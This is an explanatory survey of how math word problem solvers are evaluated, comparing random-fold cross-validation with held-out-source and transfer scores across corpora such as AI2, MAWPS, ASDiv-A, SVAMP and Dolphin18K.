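# Math word problem solvers trained on one corpus and tested on a harder one

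## Word problems, solvers and two ways of scoring them

A math word problem is a short text that describes a situation with numbers and asks for an unknown quantity. A solver is any system that maps such a text to an expression or an answer. Daniel Bobrow wrote one of the first solvers in 1964, and for decades its successors used hand-written rules. From 2014 on, researchers turned to solvers that learn from examples, first with statistical methods and then with neural networks (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2022, *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*).

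A solver that learns needs a corpus, a collection of problems with their equations and answers. The best solver tested in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) reached 88.7% and 82.2% on held-out problems from two standard English corpora, but 43.8% on a new test set of the same school level. Such a drop can mean that the solver learned something narrower than arithmetic, that the new problems are harder, or both. To tell which, we have to consider carefully what each score measures.

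### From a story to an expression

Here is a problem of the simplest kind:

> Nina had 9 stamps and Omar had 4 stamps. Nina gave 2 stamps to Omar. How many stamps does Nina have now?

The problem's first two sentences form the body, and the last is the question. The solver has to produce an expression, here 9 − 2, whose value is the answer, 7. It also has to choose the right numbers, since Omar's 4 stamps are irrelevant to this question. If the question asks about Omar instead, the body stays the same and the expression becomes 4 + 2.

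An equation template is an equation with its numbers replaced by placeholders. For Nina's stamps the template is N1 − N2, with the placeholders numbered in the order the expression uses them. *MAWPS* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of (12 × 2) + 7 and (6 × 15) + 105, which share one template. Templates matter because some early solvers could only fill in templates that were in their training data, so they could not solve a problem that needed a new one, however easy the arithmetic.

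The usual measure of success is execution accuracy, the share of problems for which the predicted expression evaluates to the annotated answer. Under this measure, 4 + 2 and 2 + 4 are both correct. A stricter measure, equation accuracy, mostly compares the predicted and annotated equations as strings of characters, so it can reject a correct expression because its terms are in a different order. Execution accuracy can count a wrong expression as correct. In a problem with the numbers 4 and 2, subtraction and division both give 2, so a solver that picks the wrong operation is still marked correct. Solvers that write out their working in sentences can also get the right answer by the wrong method. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, graded such solutions by the final number alone and noted that some reach it by flawed reasoning.

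### Cross-validation

Most of the English arithmetic corpora hold a few hundred to a few thousand problems. Reserving a large part of so small a collection for testing would starve the solver of examples, and a small part would give a shaky score. The standard way around this is k-fold cross-validation:

1. Cut the corpus into k parts of about equal size, the folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train a solver on the remaining k − 1.
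3. Test that solver on the fold set aside and record its accuracy.
4. Start again with an untrained solver and a different fold, until every fold has served once as the test.
5. Average the k accuracies.

If A₁ to Aₖ are the accuracies from the k rounds, the cross-validation score is

CV = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₖ) / k.

ASDiv-A, a corpus of 1,218 problems, comes with five folds, four of 238 problems and one of 266. In four of the five cross-validation rounds, the solver therefore trains on 980 problems and is tested on the other 238. Miao, Liang and Su (2020), in *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*, made these folds by randomly splitting each problem type (addition, subtraction and so on) into five nearly equal parts, so every fold has nearly the same mix of types as the whole corpus.

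With that design, the score estimates accuracy on new problems drawn from the same sources in the same proportions. This is useful to someone who wants to mark more worksheets from the same publisher. The score is a poor guide to accuracy on problems that somebody else wrote, because random folds put each publisher's habits of phrasing in both the training and test sets.

The extreme case is a problem with a near copy elsewhere in the corpus. Lexical overlap, the degree to which problems in a corpus reuse the same words, gives a rough idea of the danger. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues compute it for a pair of problems p and q as

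|W(p) ∩ W(q)| / |W(p) ∪ W(q)|,

where W(p) is the set of distinct words and two-word sequences in p, and then average over all pairs. For the corpora that they collected the averages lie between 5.7% and 9.4%. These look harmless, but an average over all pairs hides the few that match. Miao and colleagues looked for each problem's closest neighbor instead, treating two problems as identical if they differ only in names and quantities. By that count 22% of the problems in one well-known corpus, AI2, have a twin, and 28% in another, IL. With five random folds, a problem with a single twin will find it among the training problems about four times in five. Cobbe and colleagues wrote their own corpus to avoid such repetition, on the ground that accuracy on held-out problems then becomes "a far more relevant metric".

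Cross-validation folds don't have to be random. A source-held-out fold contains all the problems from one source, so the solver tested on it has not trained on that source. *Learning to Solve Arithmetic Word Problems with Verb Categorization* (Hosseini, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2014) came close to this by using three separately compiled sets of problems as its folds. Two of the sets came from the same website, Math-Aids, so only the third, from IXL, tested the solver on a source missing from its training. *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (Roy and Roth, 2015) later held out whole problem types. Both procedures are called cross-validation, but they are much harder for a solver than random folds. Below, an unqualified "cross-validation score" means a score from folds that mix the sources.

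### The transfer score and the transfer gap

A transfer score is accuracy on a test set from a different source or construction than the training data. The transfer gap is the difference, in percentage points:

transfer gap = cross-validation score − transfer score.

The 2021 figures come from Graph2Tree, a neural network that represents the text as a graph and builds the expression as a tree. It scored 82.2% in cross-validation on ASDiv-A. Patel and colleagues then trained it on ASDiv-A and a larger corpus, MAWPS, together, and it scored 43.8% on their new test set, SVAMP, a gap of 38.4 points. A shortage of training data cannot explain the gap, because the solver had more training examples for the SVAMP test than in any round of cross-validation on ASDiv-A. The gap would be 44.9 points if measured from the solver's cross-validation score on MAWPS, 88.7%, so a gap means little without the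 name of the corpus it is measured from. These are raw differences, without error bars or any adjustment for the starting score.

A solver does not always score lower on a corpus it wasn't trained on. When Patel and colleagues trained Graph2Tree on ASDiv-A alone and tested it on MAWPS, it scored 82%, about the same as its score on ASDiv-A. When they trained it on MAWPS and tested it on ASDiv-A, it scored 73%. How well a solver transfers depends on the pair of corpora and on which one it is trained on.

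A toy example shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose a corpus has ten problems. Five are like this one: "Ben had 12 apples. Ben gave Lea 5 apples. How many has Ben now?" In the other five, someone finds things and ends up with more, so "gave" always means subtraction in this corpus. Suppose a solver learns one rule: if the word "gave" occurs, subtract the smaller number from the larger, and otherwise add.

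Cross-validation splits the ten problems into five folds of two and sets aside a different fold in each of five rounds. At least three problems of each sort always remain for training, and all of them fit the rule. The rule also solves both of the problems set aside in every round, so the cross-validation score is 100%.

Now suppose that Adam has 15 marbles, and the problem continues: "Sam gave Adam 27 marbles. How many has Adam now?" The answer is 42, but the rule yields 27 − 15 = 12. On a test set of ten "gave" problems, five about the giver and five about the receiver, the rule would score 50%, a transfer gap of 50 points. Ten thousand more problems like the original ten would not have exposed the fault. A solver that kept track of who holds the marbles would also have scored 100% in cross-validation, so we couldn't tell the two solvers apart from that score alone.

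The one-word rule is a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the equation within a corpus but not in general. Real corpora contain exceptions to it. In one AI2 problem, Dan gives Sally 41 cards and the question is about Sally, so "gave" goes with addition. But Patel and colleagues still found one-word shortcuts when they trained a small network on ASDiv-A with no information about word order. Its predictions usually depended on a single word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at "every" house, to 8 houses, and the network correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the researchers changed the problem so that John delivers 24 letters in all and the question asks for the number of houses, the network multiplied again and got 72. They say that a solver this brittle can earn a respectable score, but not that all stronger solvers work this way.

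A challenge set is a set of problems written to defeat shortcuts and meant only for testing, not training. SVAMP is a challenge set made by varying existing problems, called seed problems.

### The corpora and what they share

Seven collections supply most of the evidence. Several go by more than one name, and several contain each other.

| Corpus | Problems | Source | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
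| AI2, also called AddSub | 395 | Two worksheet sites, Math-Aids and IXL | Addition and subtraction |
| IL, also called SingleOp | 562 | Worksheet sites, with some near copies removed | One step, any of the four basic operations |
| AllArith | 831 | Earlier corpora pooled, with near copies removed | The four operations, one or more steps |
| MAWPS | 3,320 in the repository; 2,373 in the arithmetic version | Five earlier corpora pooled and extended | The four operations; some problems need several equations |
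| ASDiv-A | 1,218 | Arithmetic part of ASDiv, which draws on 28 websites | The four operations, at most two steps |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | Variations on 100 seed problems from ASDiv-A | The four operations, at most two steps |
| GSM8K | About 8,500, of which 1,000 for testing | Written for the purpose by human problem writers | The four operations, two to eight steps |

MAWPS combines AddSub (395 problems), SingleOp (562), MultiArith (600 two-step problems), SingleEq (508 problems with one equation each) and SimulEq (1,155 algebra problems, some with two equations). These add up to 3,220 problems, 100 fewer than the 3,320 that Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues report. Patel and colleagues used the 2,373 problems that have a single unknown.

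AllArith draws on much of the same material. Roy and Roth (2017), in *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, pooled the arithmetic corpora then available and removed problems until no two shared more than 80% of their words and two-word sequences. Sundaram and colleagues list the sources as AddSub, SingleOp and SingleEq. Those three hold 1,465 problems, so if the list is complete, little more than half were kept. Their survey is less reliable on dataset sizes. It describes ASDiv-A as a part of MAWPS with 2,373 problems, but Miao and colleagues collected ASDiv separately and counted 1,218 problems in the arithmetic part.

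These overlaps limit which pairs of corpora can yield a transfer score. Training on MAWPS and testing on AI2 would not measure transfer, because MAWPS contains AI2. ASDiv-A contains the seed problems for SVAMP, including their names and objects, so for a solver trained on all of ASDiv-A, SVAMP tests transfer to a different construction but hardly to a different source. For language models trained on large parts of the web, the problem is contamination, where the training data contains test problems or close copies of them. Outsiders often cannot check for this.

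### Harder for whom

SVAMP is harder than the existing corpora for solvers, but Patel and colleagues describe it as similar in difficulty for humans. No problem in it needs more than two operations, the average is 1.24 against 1.23 in ASDiv-A, and the school level stops at grade four. They base their comparison on grade level and equation length and report no trial with schoolchildren, but a child who can solve the problem about Nina's stamps could probably solve the one about Omar's too. Hosseini and colleagues had already noted in 2014 that a child finds the language of such problems trivial but may struggle with the reasoning, while the reverse was true of their program.

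GSM8K is harder for people as well. Cobbe and colleagues expect a bright middle-school student to solve every problem, a higher level than grade four, and the solutions take two to eight steps. Longer solutions lower accuracy even when the problems come from the same source. A solver that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will solve 90% of two-step problems but only 66% of eight-step ones.

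Accuracy also falls as problems get harder when a solver is trained and tested on the same corpus. Miao and colleagues cross-validated GTS, another neural solver that builds expressions as trees, on all of ASDiv. It solved 64% of the grade-one problems, 34% in grade four and 1% in grade six. Part of that drop occurs because the upper grades include geometry and other material that an arithmetic solver was not designed to handle.

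A transfer gap between an easy corpus and GSM8K would therefore reflect both unfamiliar wording and longer chains of calculation, without showing how much each contributes. One way to start separating them is to use a target-trained score, which is the accuracy on the harder test set when part of that set is also used for training. If the score recovers, the solver mainly lacked the right examples. If it stays low, difficulty is more likely the explanation, though the solver may also need more examples than a set of a thousand problems can provide.

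## 2014–2015: Holding out a whole source or problem type

A solver may score lower on a new test set because the new problems are harder. Hosseini and colleagues ruled out that explanation in 2014 by testing two solvers twice on the same 395 problems, the AI2 corpus. In one test, each fold was one of the corpus's three sets: MA1 (134 problems) and MA2 (121) from Math-Aids, and IXL (140) from the website of that name. In the other, they pooled the problems and drew three folds at random. The solvers trained on roughly 260 problems at a time in both tests. The two solvers ranked differently in the two tests, although only the choice of training problems had changed.

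### How the two solvers work

Hosseini and colleagues built one of the solvers, ARIS, which tracks who holds how many of what as the story goes on. ARIS first cuts the text into fragments, each with a verb, a kind of object, a quantity and one or two containers, which are the people or places that hold the objects. It then assigns each fragment's verb to one of seven categories.

| Category | Effect on the quantity | Example |
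|---|---|---|
| Observation | Sets it in one container | There were 28 bales of hay in the barn |
| Positive | Raises it in one container | Joan went to 4 football games |
| Negative | Lowers it in one container | John lost 3 balloons |
| Positive transfer | Moves it from the second container to the first | Mike's dad borrowed 7 nickels from Mike |
| Negative transfer | Moves it from the first container to the second | Jason placed 131 erasers in the drawer |
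| Construct | Raises it in both containers | Karen added walnuts to a trail mix |
| Destroy | Lowers it in both containers | The rabbits ate 4 of Dan's potatoes |

In the problem about Nina's stamps, Nina starts with 9 and Omar with 4. "Gave" is a negative transfer, so ARIS would record 9 − 2 for Nina and 4 + 2 for Omar, then return whichever number the question asks for. It can also solve for an unknown amount. If Liz has 9 kittens, gives some to Joan and has 5 left, ARIS writes Liz's kittens as 9 − x, sets this equal to 5 and finds x = 4.

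The verb classifier in ARIS is trained on examples, and the rest of the system uses hand-written rules. The classifier's features are the verb's similarity to 21 seed verbs, its categories in the lexical database WordNet, and the grammar of the sentence. The verb itself is not a feature, so ARIS can classify verbs that never occur in the training problems.

Kushman, Artzi and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Automatically Solve Algebra Word Problems*, introduced the other solver, which Hosseini and colleagues call KAZB. Nate Kushman is an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with KAZB is an unlikely reason for its results. KAZB collects equation templates from the training problems. Given a new problem x, it considers different ways of choosing a template and filling its slots with numbers from the text. It gives each such combination y the probability

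p(y | x) = exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ · φ(x, y′)),

where φ(x, y) is a list of features, θ holds the weights learned in training, and the sum runs over all the combinations y′. KAZB adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to the same answer and returns the most probable answer. For Nina's stamps, the candidates would include 9 − 2, 9 − 4 and 4 + 2, provided that both templates occur in the training data.

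Some features link single words and two-word sequences to a template. For example, Kushman and colleagues suggest that "chemist" might indicate an equation about mixing solutions. These links help as long as new problems use the same words in the same way. Other features concern pairs of slots, such as whether two numbers belong to the same noun. On KAZB's original corpus, removing the pair features cut accuracy from 68.7% to 42.8%, while removing the links between whole texts and templates cut it only to 63.8%.

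That corpus also suited KAZB, which needs familiar templates. Kushman and colleagues took 1,024 algebra problems from a tutoring website and discarded every problem whose template occurred fewer than six times, leaving 514 problems with 28 templates. In five-fold cross-validation, KAZB solved 86.1% of the problems whose template occurred more than 20 times, but about half of the others.

### The ranking reverses

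The table gives the percentage of AI2 problems solved. The column for each of the three sets shows accuracy on that set after training on the other two.

| Solver | MA1 | IXL | MA2 | Overall, sets held out | Overall, random folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | 83.6 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| KAZB | 89.6 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 64.0 | 81.8 |
| ARIS, no verb in both training and test | 83.9 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 76.5 | not reported |
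| ARIS with hand-labeled verb categories | 94.0 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 84.0 | not reported |
| Majority baseline | 45.5 | 71.4 | 23.7 | 48.9 | not reported |

KAZB leads ARIS by 2.3 points with random folds but trails it by 13.7 when whole sets are held out. If we treat the held-out average as a transfer score, the transfer gap (the drop from the random-fold score) is 17.8 points for KAZB and 1.8 for ARIS.

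KAZB's lead with random folds is too small to show that it was the better solver even there. The lead is about nine problems, from a single random division, and a score near 80% on 395 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. Hosseini and colleagues report no significance test for it. KAZB's fall of 17.8 points is much larger, at about 70 problems. The random folds alone gave no reason to avoid KAZB, though it solved only half of the IXL problems when its training data came from Math-Aids.

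KAZB beat ARIS by 6 points on MA1. MA1 and MA2 come from the same website, and each is in the training data when the other is the test set, so word patterns should carry over between them. Yet KAZB solved only 51.2% of MA2. MA2 problems are longer, averaging 4.48 sentences against 3.5 in MA1, and contain more irrelevant information. KAZB has to learn from examples which numbers to leave out, and the other two sets contain fewer such examples. ARIS has a hand-written rule that discards quantities whose object or adjectives do not match the question, so some of its advantage on MA2 is probably unrelated to verbs.

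On IXL, KAZB fell 20 points below the majority baseline, which uses ARIS's rules but treats every change as an increase. The baseline solves 71.4% of IXL problems, so most of them can be solved without telling gains from losses. It solves only 45.5% of MA1 and 23.7% of MA2. KAZB gives each template a weight that does not depend on the text, so training on Math-Aids could have made it choose subtraction too often on IXL. Unfamiliar wording may also have lowered its score, but Hosseini and colleagues did not separate the two causes. They also did not count how many problems KAZB missed because it lacked the right template.

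ARIS's 75.0% on IXL is less impressive because it is only 3.6 points, or about five problems, above the same baseline. Its stable accuracy is good evidence that its verb categories still work on a new source, but the IXL result alone would be weak evidence that it understands the stories.

### New verbs and harder sources

ARIS might have done well on held-out sets because the sets share verbs. Of the 118 verbs in the corpus, 64 occur in the two Math-Aids sets and 54 only in IXL. To test this, Hosseini and colleagues trained a variant of ARIS so that no verb occurred in both the training and test data. Overall accuracy fell from 77.7% to 76.5%. It dropped by 4.6 points on MA2 but rose slightly on MA1 and IXL.

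Accuracy depended mostly on the features that compare verbs with the seed verbs. Without them, the variant solved 65.4% of the problems. The separation was imperfect because the researchers chose the seed verbs by labeling 65 verbs picked at random from all three sets, so some of the supposedly new verbs had already influenced the features. ARIS also had the advantage of training on hand-labeled verb categories, while KAZB learned from equations and answers.

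The version of ARIS with hand-labeled verb categories uses no learned classifier, so a change of training data cannot affect it. Its accuracy still drops from 94.0% on MA1 to 77.1% on IXL, so the IXL problems are harder for ARIS's rules. With the learned classifier, ARIS comes within about two points of this version on IXL, so better transfer of its verb knowledge could have raised its score there very little.

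Many of the remaining errors involve unstated facts that a child would fill in without noticing. In one problem, Sara's school plays 12 games and wins 4, and the question is how many it lost. Solving it requires knowing that the games played are the games won plus the games lost. Hosseini and colleagues attributed 13% of this version's 63 errors to missing knowledge of this kind, about how a whole divides into parts. Another 26% came from problems that required some other unstated inference, and 19% came from irrelevant information.

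The difference between the MA1 and IXL columns therefore reflects both how hard the problems are and how well the solver transfers. The two overall scores cover the same 395 problems, so comparing them avoids differences in problem difficulty.

### What was missing from the training data

That comparison doesn't show what KAZB lacked when a whole set was missing from its training. Hosseini and colleagues describe the three sets as mathematically similar but different in language. For IXL, the number of steps per problem supports the claim of mathematical similarity. According to *The Gap of Semantic Parsing* (2018), a survey of solvers, 21 of the 140 IXL problems need more than one step, about the same share as in MA1. The share in MA2 is somewhat higher, at 25 of 121.

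The problem types are less evenly spread. Mitra and Baral (2016), in *Learning To Use Formulas To Solve Simple Arithmetic Problems*, sorted the corpus into three types. Change problems involve a quantity that rises or falls, part-whole problems relate a total to its parts, and comparison problems ask for the difference between two quantities. MA1 has 74 change problems and MA2 has 68, but IXL has only 18. All 33 comparison problems are in IXL. One gives a county's egg production for two years and asks how many more eggs the farms produced in the second.

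Mitra and Baral trained their solver on the same held-out sets, and it solved 86.07% of the problems overall. All 33 comparison problems, 8% of the corpus, were in IXL, so the solver had no comparison problems to train on when IXL was the test set. It recognized none of the 33 as comparisons, though it still solved 18 of them with the part-whole formula. When they spread the 33 problems evenly over the three sets, the solver failed to recognize only two, and its overall accuracy rose to 90.38%.

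A solver can therefore lose accuracy on a held-out source because its training data lacks a kind of problem, even if it handles new wording well. KAZB would already have had the template for the egg problem, since 4,636 − 1,416 has the same form as Nina's 9 − 2, but it would have had no comparison problem from which to learn when to use that template. This may partly explain its losses on IXL.

Other evidence suggests that KAZB depends on repetition. In *Parsing Algebraic Word Problems into Equations*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2015) tested it on subsets of another corpus that repeated fewer words and templates, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 26%. The AI2 experiment also shows that ordinary cross-validation can completely hide this dependence. But it covers only two websites, so we cannot use it to estimate how much accuracy would fall on a typical new source.

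### Near copies and new combinations of operations

In 2015, Roy and Roth kept the three AI2 sets as folds and designed different folds for two other corpora. Their solver breaks an expression into decisions about pairs of numbers. In one of their problems, Gwen has 3 shelves of mystery books and 5 shelves of picture books, with 9 books on each shelf. The expression is (3 + 5) × 9, so addition joins 3 and 5, and multiplication joins 9 to each of them. One classifier scores the possible operations for each pair, and another scores how likely each number is to be irrelevant, such as the 2 in "2 types of books".

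The solver then searches for the expression E with the highest total,

Score(E) = w · Σ IRR(q) + Σ PAIR(qᵢ, qⱼ, operation),

where the first sum covers the numbers that E leaves out, the second covers every pair that it uses, and w sets the balance between them. Two constraints narrow the search. The solver prefers positive answers, and whole numbers when the question begins with "how many". It needs no stored template, so it can combine addition and multiplication even if no training problem contains both.

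| Corpus | What each fold keeps together | Roy and Roth, both constraints | KAZB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | One of the three original sets | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| IL | Clusters of near copies | 73.9% | 73.7% |
| CommonCore | One pair of operations | 45.2% | 2.3% |

The whole-number constraint lowered the solver's accuracy on AI2. Without it the solver reached 78.0%, which Roy and Roth present as an improvement on ARIS's 77.7%. The difference is about one problem, and they tried four settings of the constraints on the same test problems.

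For IL, a corpus of one-step problems, Roy and Roth replaced the numbers and nouns with part-of-speech tags and grouped problems whose text was then more than 90% similar. They kept at most five problems from each group and put them in the same fold, so a solver could not train on one and be tested on another. An earlier solver from the same research group had scored 86.9% in two-fold cross-validation on the larger collection from which IL came. It scored 52.7% with the new folds, which Roy and Roth attribute to its reliance on particular words and on the text around each number. The comparison does not show how much of the drop was due to near copies, because pruning also changed the mix of problems and the amount of training data.

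KAZB did not have the same trouble on IL, where it almost matched Roy and Roth's solver. Roy and Roth attribute this to the small number of templates in the corpus. Keeping near copies of test problems out of training does little to lower a template solver's accuracy if the training problems still use the same templates.

The CommonCore folds took the templates away. Roy and Roth collected 600 two-step problems from one worksheet website, 100 for each of six types:

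- addition followed by subtraction
- subtraction followed by addition
- addition and multiplication
- addition and division
- subtraction and multiplication
- subtraction and division

Each fold held all the problems of one type, so solvers were tested on a type that was absent from their training data. When problems like Gwen's are the test, the training data has addition in some problems and multiplication in others, but never both in the same problem. KAZB solved 2.3%, as expected of a solver that cannot build a new template. Because the score reflects this design limit, it is weak evidence of how well KAZB reads problems.

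Roy and Roth's 45.2% accuracy shows that a solver can sometimes assemble a combination it has not practiced. However, much of this success came from the constraints. Without them, accuracy was 29.6%, and the classifier for pairs of numbers got every pair right in only 25.8% of the problems. The constraints sensibly reject negative and fractional answers, but they were written by hand and did not have to be learned from the training problems.

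CommonCore has no score from folds that mix the types, so we cannot calculate how much the missing combinations lowered accuracy. Two-step problems may have been hard for the solver anyway. In 2017, Roy and Roth added two criticisms of their earlier evaluation. They had tested different problem types separately, so the scores did not show whether a solver could tell the types apart. In the released problems, irrelevant quantities were also written in words and relevant ones in digits, which removed the challenge of detecting the irrelevant ones.

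Later researchers did not always keep these folds. *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems Automatically Using Transformer and Unambiguous Representations* (2019) uses AI2, IL and the 600 CommonCore problems, but trains on a random 95% of each corpus and tests on the rest, averaging three runs. That leaves about 20 AI2 test problems per run, and the training data would normally include all three of AI2's original sets and all six CommonCore problem types. Such scores are not comparable with ARIS's 77.7% or Roy and Roth's 45.2%, even though the corpora have the same names.

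## 2016–2018: Repeated problems, and edited copies with new answers

Holding out a whole source removes its wording from the training data, but it can also remove a kind of problem, as happened with the comparison problems in IXL. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers tried two other ways to stop solvers from relying on familiar wording. One was to keep only the problems in a corpus that were least alike. The other was to edit familiar problems just enough to change their answers.

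### Selecting problems that repeat each other less

MAWPS comes with a tool that selects a subset of a corpus with little repetition. The tool can reduce lexical overlap or template overlap, which is the share of problem pairs with the same equation template:

Tmpl(D) = pairs in D with the same template / all pairs in D.

If a corpus has four problems, three with the template N1 − N2 and one with N1 + N2, three of the six pairs share a template, so the template overlap is 50%.

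Finding the subset with the lowest possible overlap would take too long for a large corpus, so Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues use an approximate method:

1. Pick one problem at random.
2. For every other problem, add up its overlap with the problems already picked.
3. Pick the one with the lowest total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset is large enough.

When the tool kept half of each corpus, lexical overlap fell by about a fifth, for example from 7.9% to 6.1% in AI2. The effect on template overlap varied much more. In Alg514, the 514 algebra problems on which Kushman and colleagues first tested KAZB, template overlap fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. In IL, it barely fell, from 25.4% to 24.7%. There was little room to go lower because IL's one-step problems offer only four operations, and even when 281 problems are spread as evenly as possible over four templates, 24.7% of the pairs match.

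### What a random half costs

A solver cross-validated on half a corpus also has half as many training problems, so its score could fall even if repetition made no difference. To check for this, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues also tested random halves. They used two solvers, KAZB and ALGES. ALGES builds candidate equations as trees, so it needs no stored templates. The table gives percent accuracy in five-fold cross-validation.

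| Solver and corpus | All problems | Random half | Half with low lexical overlap | Half with low template overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGES on SingleEq | 72.2 | 67.2 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| KAZB on Alg514 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 61.1 | 59.9 |

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues conclude that corpus size matters less than overlap. The KAZB scores fit this conclusion. Using a random half of the corpus lowered the score by 1.9 points, and reducing overlap lowered it by another 5.7 or 6.9. The ALGES scores don't fit, because the random half lowered the score by 5.0 points, while lower lexical overlap took off only another 3.6 and lower template overlap almost nothing more. Each half has only about 250 problems, which gives every score a standard error of about 3 points, so the extra 3.6 could be chance.

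Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues had reported in 2015 that KAZB fell from 67% to 26% on subsets with less repetition, but the random halves also cast some doubt on whether less repetition caused the fall. The smallest subset had 63 problems, which left about 50 for training in each round, and they tested no random subset of that size. ALGES fell only from 72% to 63% on the same problems, so about 50 examples were enough for one solver, but KAZB may need more. Lexical and template overlap also fell together in these subsets, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

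A random half does not solve every difficulty, because the tool changes the test problems as well as the training problems, and problems that share few words with the rest may be unusual in other ways that make them harder. The 2014 comparison of ARIS and KAZB avoided this difficulty because its test problems never changed.

### AllArith and its two halves

Roy and Roth used the MAWPS tool to select two subsets of 415 problems each from AllArith, their pool of 831 arithmetic problems with all quantities rewritten as digits. One subset has low lexical overlap and the other has low template overlap, and some problems appear in both.

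They tested four solvers. LCA++ is their 2015 solver, changed to use more of the words around each number and to allow answers that aren't whole numbers. UNITDEP adds a check on units. In one problem, Isabel picks 66 flowers for bouquets of 8, 10 of the flowers wilt, and the question is how many bouquets she can still make. Both 66 and 10 count flowers, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other. The 8 is a rate, flowers per bouquet, and the question asks for bouquets, so the solver should divide by 8. UNITDEP predicts these relations together with the expression and rules out combinations that contradict each other. The correct expression is (66 − 10) / 8, which gives 7 bouquets.

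The table gives accuracy in five-fold cross-validation with random folds, in percent.

| Solver | AllArith, 831 problems | Low lexical overlap, 415 | Low template overlap, 415 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITDEP | 81.7 | 68.9 | 79.5 |
| LCA++ | 79.4 | 63.6 | 74.7 |
| KAZB | 73.7 | 65.5 | 71.3 |
| ALGES | 60.4 | 51.5 | 51.0 |

LCA++ lost 15.8 points on the half with low lexical overlap, and UNITDEP lost 12.8. On the half with low template overlap, LCA++ lost 4.7 and UNITDEP lost 2.2. Roy and Roth attribute the smaller losses to the small number of templates in arithmetic problems. Even KAZB, which cannot solve a problem without a stored template, lost only 2.4 points on the half with low template overlap.

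Roy and Roth did not test a random half of AllArith. *Reasoning About Quantities in Natural Language*, Roy's 2017 doctoral thesis, reprints the same scores without adding a test of this kind. The half with low template overlap can partly substitute for a random half because it has the same number of problems. LCA++ scored 11.1 points lower on the half with low lexical overlap than on the low-template half, and UNITDEP scored 10.6 points lower. A shortage of training data cannot explain those differences, although the problems in the low-lexical half may also have been harder. ALGES scored nearly the same on both halves, so the smaller corpus alone could explain its losses.

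The size of the fall is less certain than it appears in the table. Roy and Roth tested the solvers again in *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving* (2017), after correcting several ungrammatical sentences in AllArith. This time LCA++ lost 11.4 points on the low-lexical half instead of 15.8, and UNITDEP lost 8.3 instead of 12.8. The selection tool starts from a random problem, so a new run could also have chosen different problems. In both tests, lower lexical overlap reduced these two solvers' scores more than lower template overlap did.

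### Copying the most similar problem

In *How Well Do Computers Solve Math Word Problems?*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2016) built SIM, a solver that only copies, which gives a more direct idea of how far repetition can go. For each new problem, SIM finds the training problem with the most similar words, giving rare words more weight, and uses its template. To decide where each number goes, it compares the new problem with the training problems that share that template, picks the one that needs the fewest word changes to match, and copies its arrangement of numbers.

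In one of their examples, sending a package costs $3.60 for up to six ounces, plus $0.45 for every ounce beyond that. The question is how heavy a $7.65 package is. If the most similar training problem has the template N1 + N2 × (x − N3) = N4, SIM can fill it in as

3.60 + 0.45 × (x − 6) = 7.65,

which gives 15 ounces. SIM uses no grammar and has no notion of what an ounce is. According to *The Gap of Semantic Parsing*, it simply fails if the two problems contain different numbers of quantities.

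On Alg514, SIM solved 71.2% of the problems, slightly more than KAZB's 68.7%, so a score near 70% is no evidence that a solver does more than find a similar problem. ZDC, a successor of KAZB that searches fewer possibilities, solved 79.7%. Copying worked less well on SingleEq, where SIM solved 49.0% and ALGES about 72%.

Huang and colleagues then tested the three solvers on Dolphin18K, a corpus of 18,460 problems that users posted on Yahoo! Answers. It is much more varied than Alg514, with 5,871 templates compared with 28. To find out why the scores were so low, they also selected the problems that use Alg514's 28 templates. From these they drew a smaller set in which each template is about as common as in Alg514. All scores in the table are percentages from five-fold cross-validation.

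| Problems | KAZB | ZDC | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alg514 | 68.7 | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| Dolphin18K, 28 templates, about as common as in Alg514 | 50.0 | 52.7 | 43.0 |
| Dolphin18K, all 2,021 problems with those 28 templates | 29.9 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Dolphin18K, 2,675 hand-annotated problems with linear equations | 10.7 | 11.1 | 13.3 |

Removing problems from the set of 2,021 raised KAZB's accuracy from 29.9% to 50.0%, even though it left less training data. Huang and colleagues think this happened because a few templates account for almost half of Alg514. A solver can do well on such a corpus by learning those few templates.

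Even when the templates and their frequencies match, all three solvers score 19 to 28 points lower on problems posted by the public than on Alg514. SIM's score drops the most, as we would expect if Alg514 repeats its wording more often. But the public's problems may also be harder to read than problems from a tutoring website, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Mistakes in the annotations explain little of the low scores. Huang and colleagues extracted most of the equations and answers automatically, and about one in ten of the extracted equation systems was wrong. *Solving Math Word Problems with Double-Decoder Transformer* (2019) also reports that a small portion of the problems in one subset lack an equation or answer, or have no solution. Even with these errors, a perfect solver should score far above 20%. ZDC did better on the automatically annotated linear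 problems (17.2%) than on the hand-annotated ones (11.1%), though it had more training data for the former.

These solvers were both trained and tested on Dolphin18K, so their low accuracy comes from the variety and difficulty of the corpus, not from transfer to a new source. Accuracy rose slowly with more training data. On a fixed test set of 1,330 problems, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 9,000 problems raised SIM's accuracy from 10.8% to 18.4% and ZDC's from 9.2% to 13.1%.

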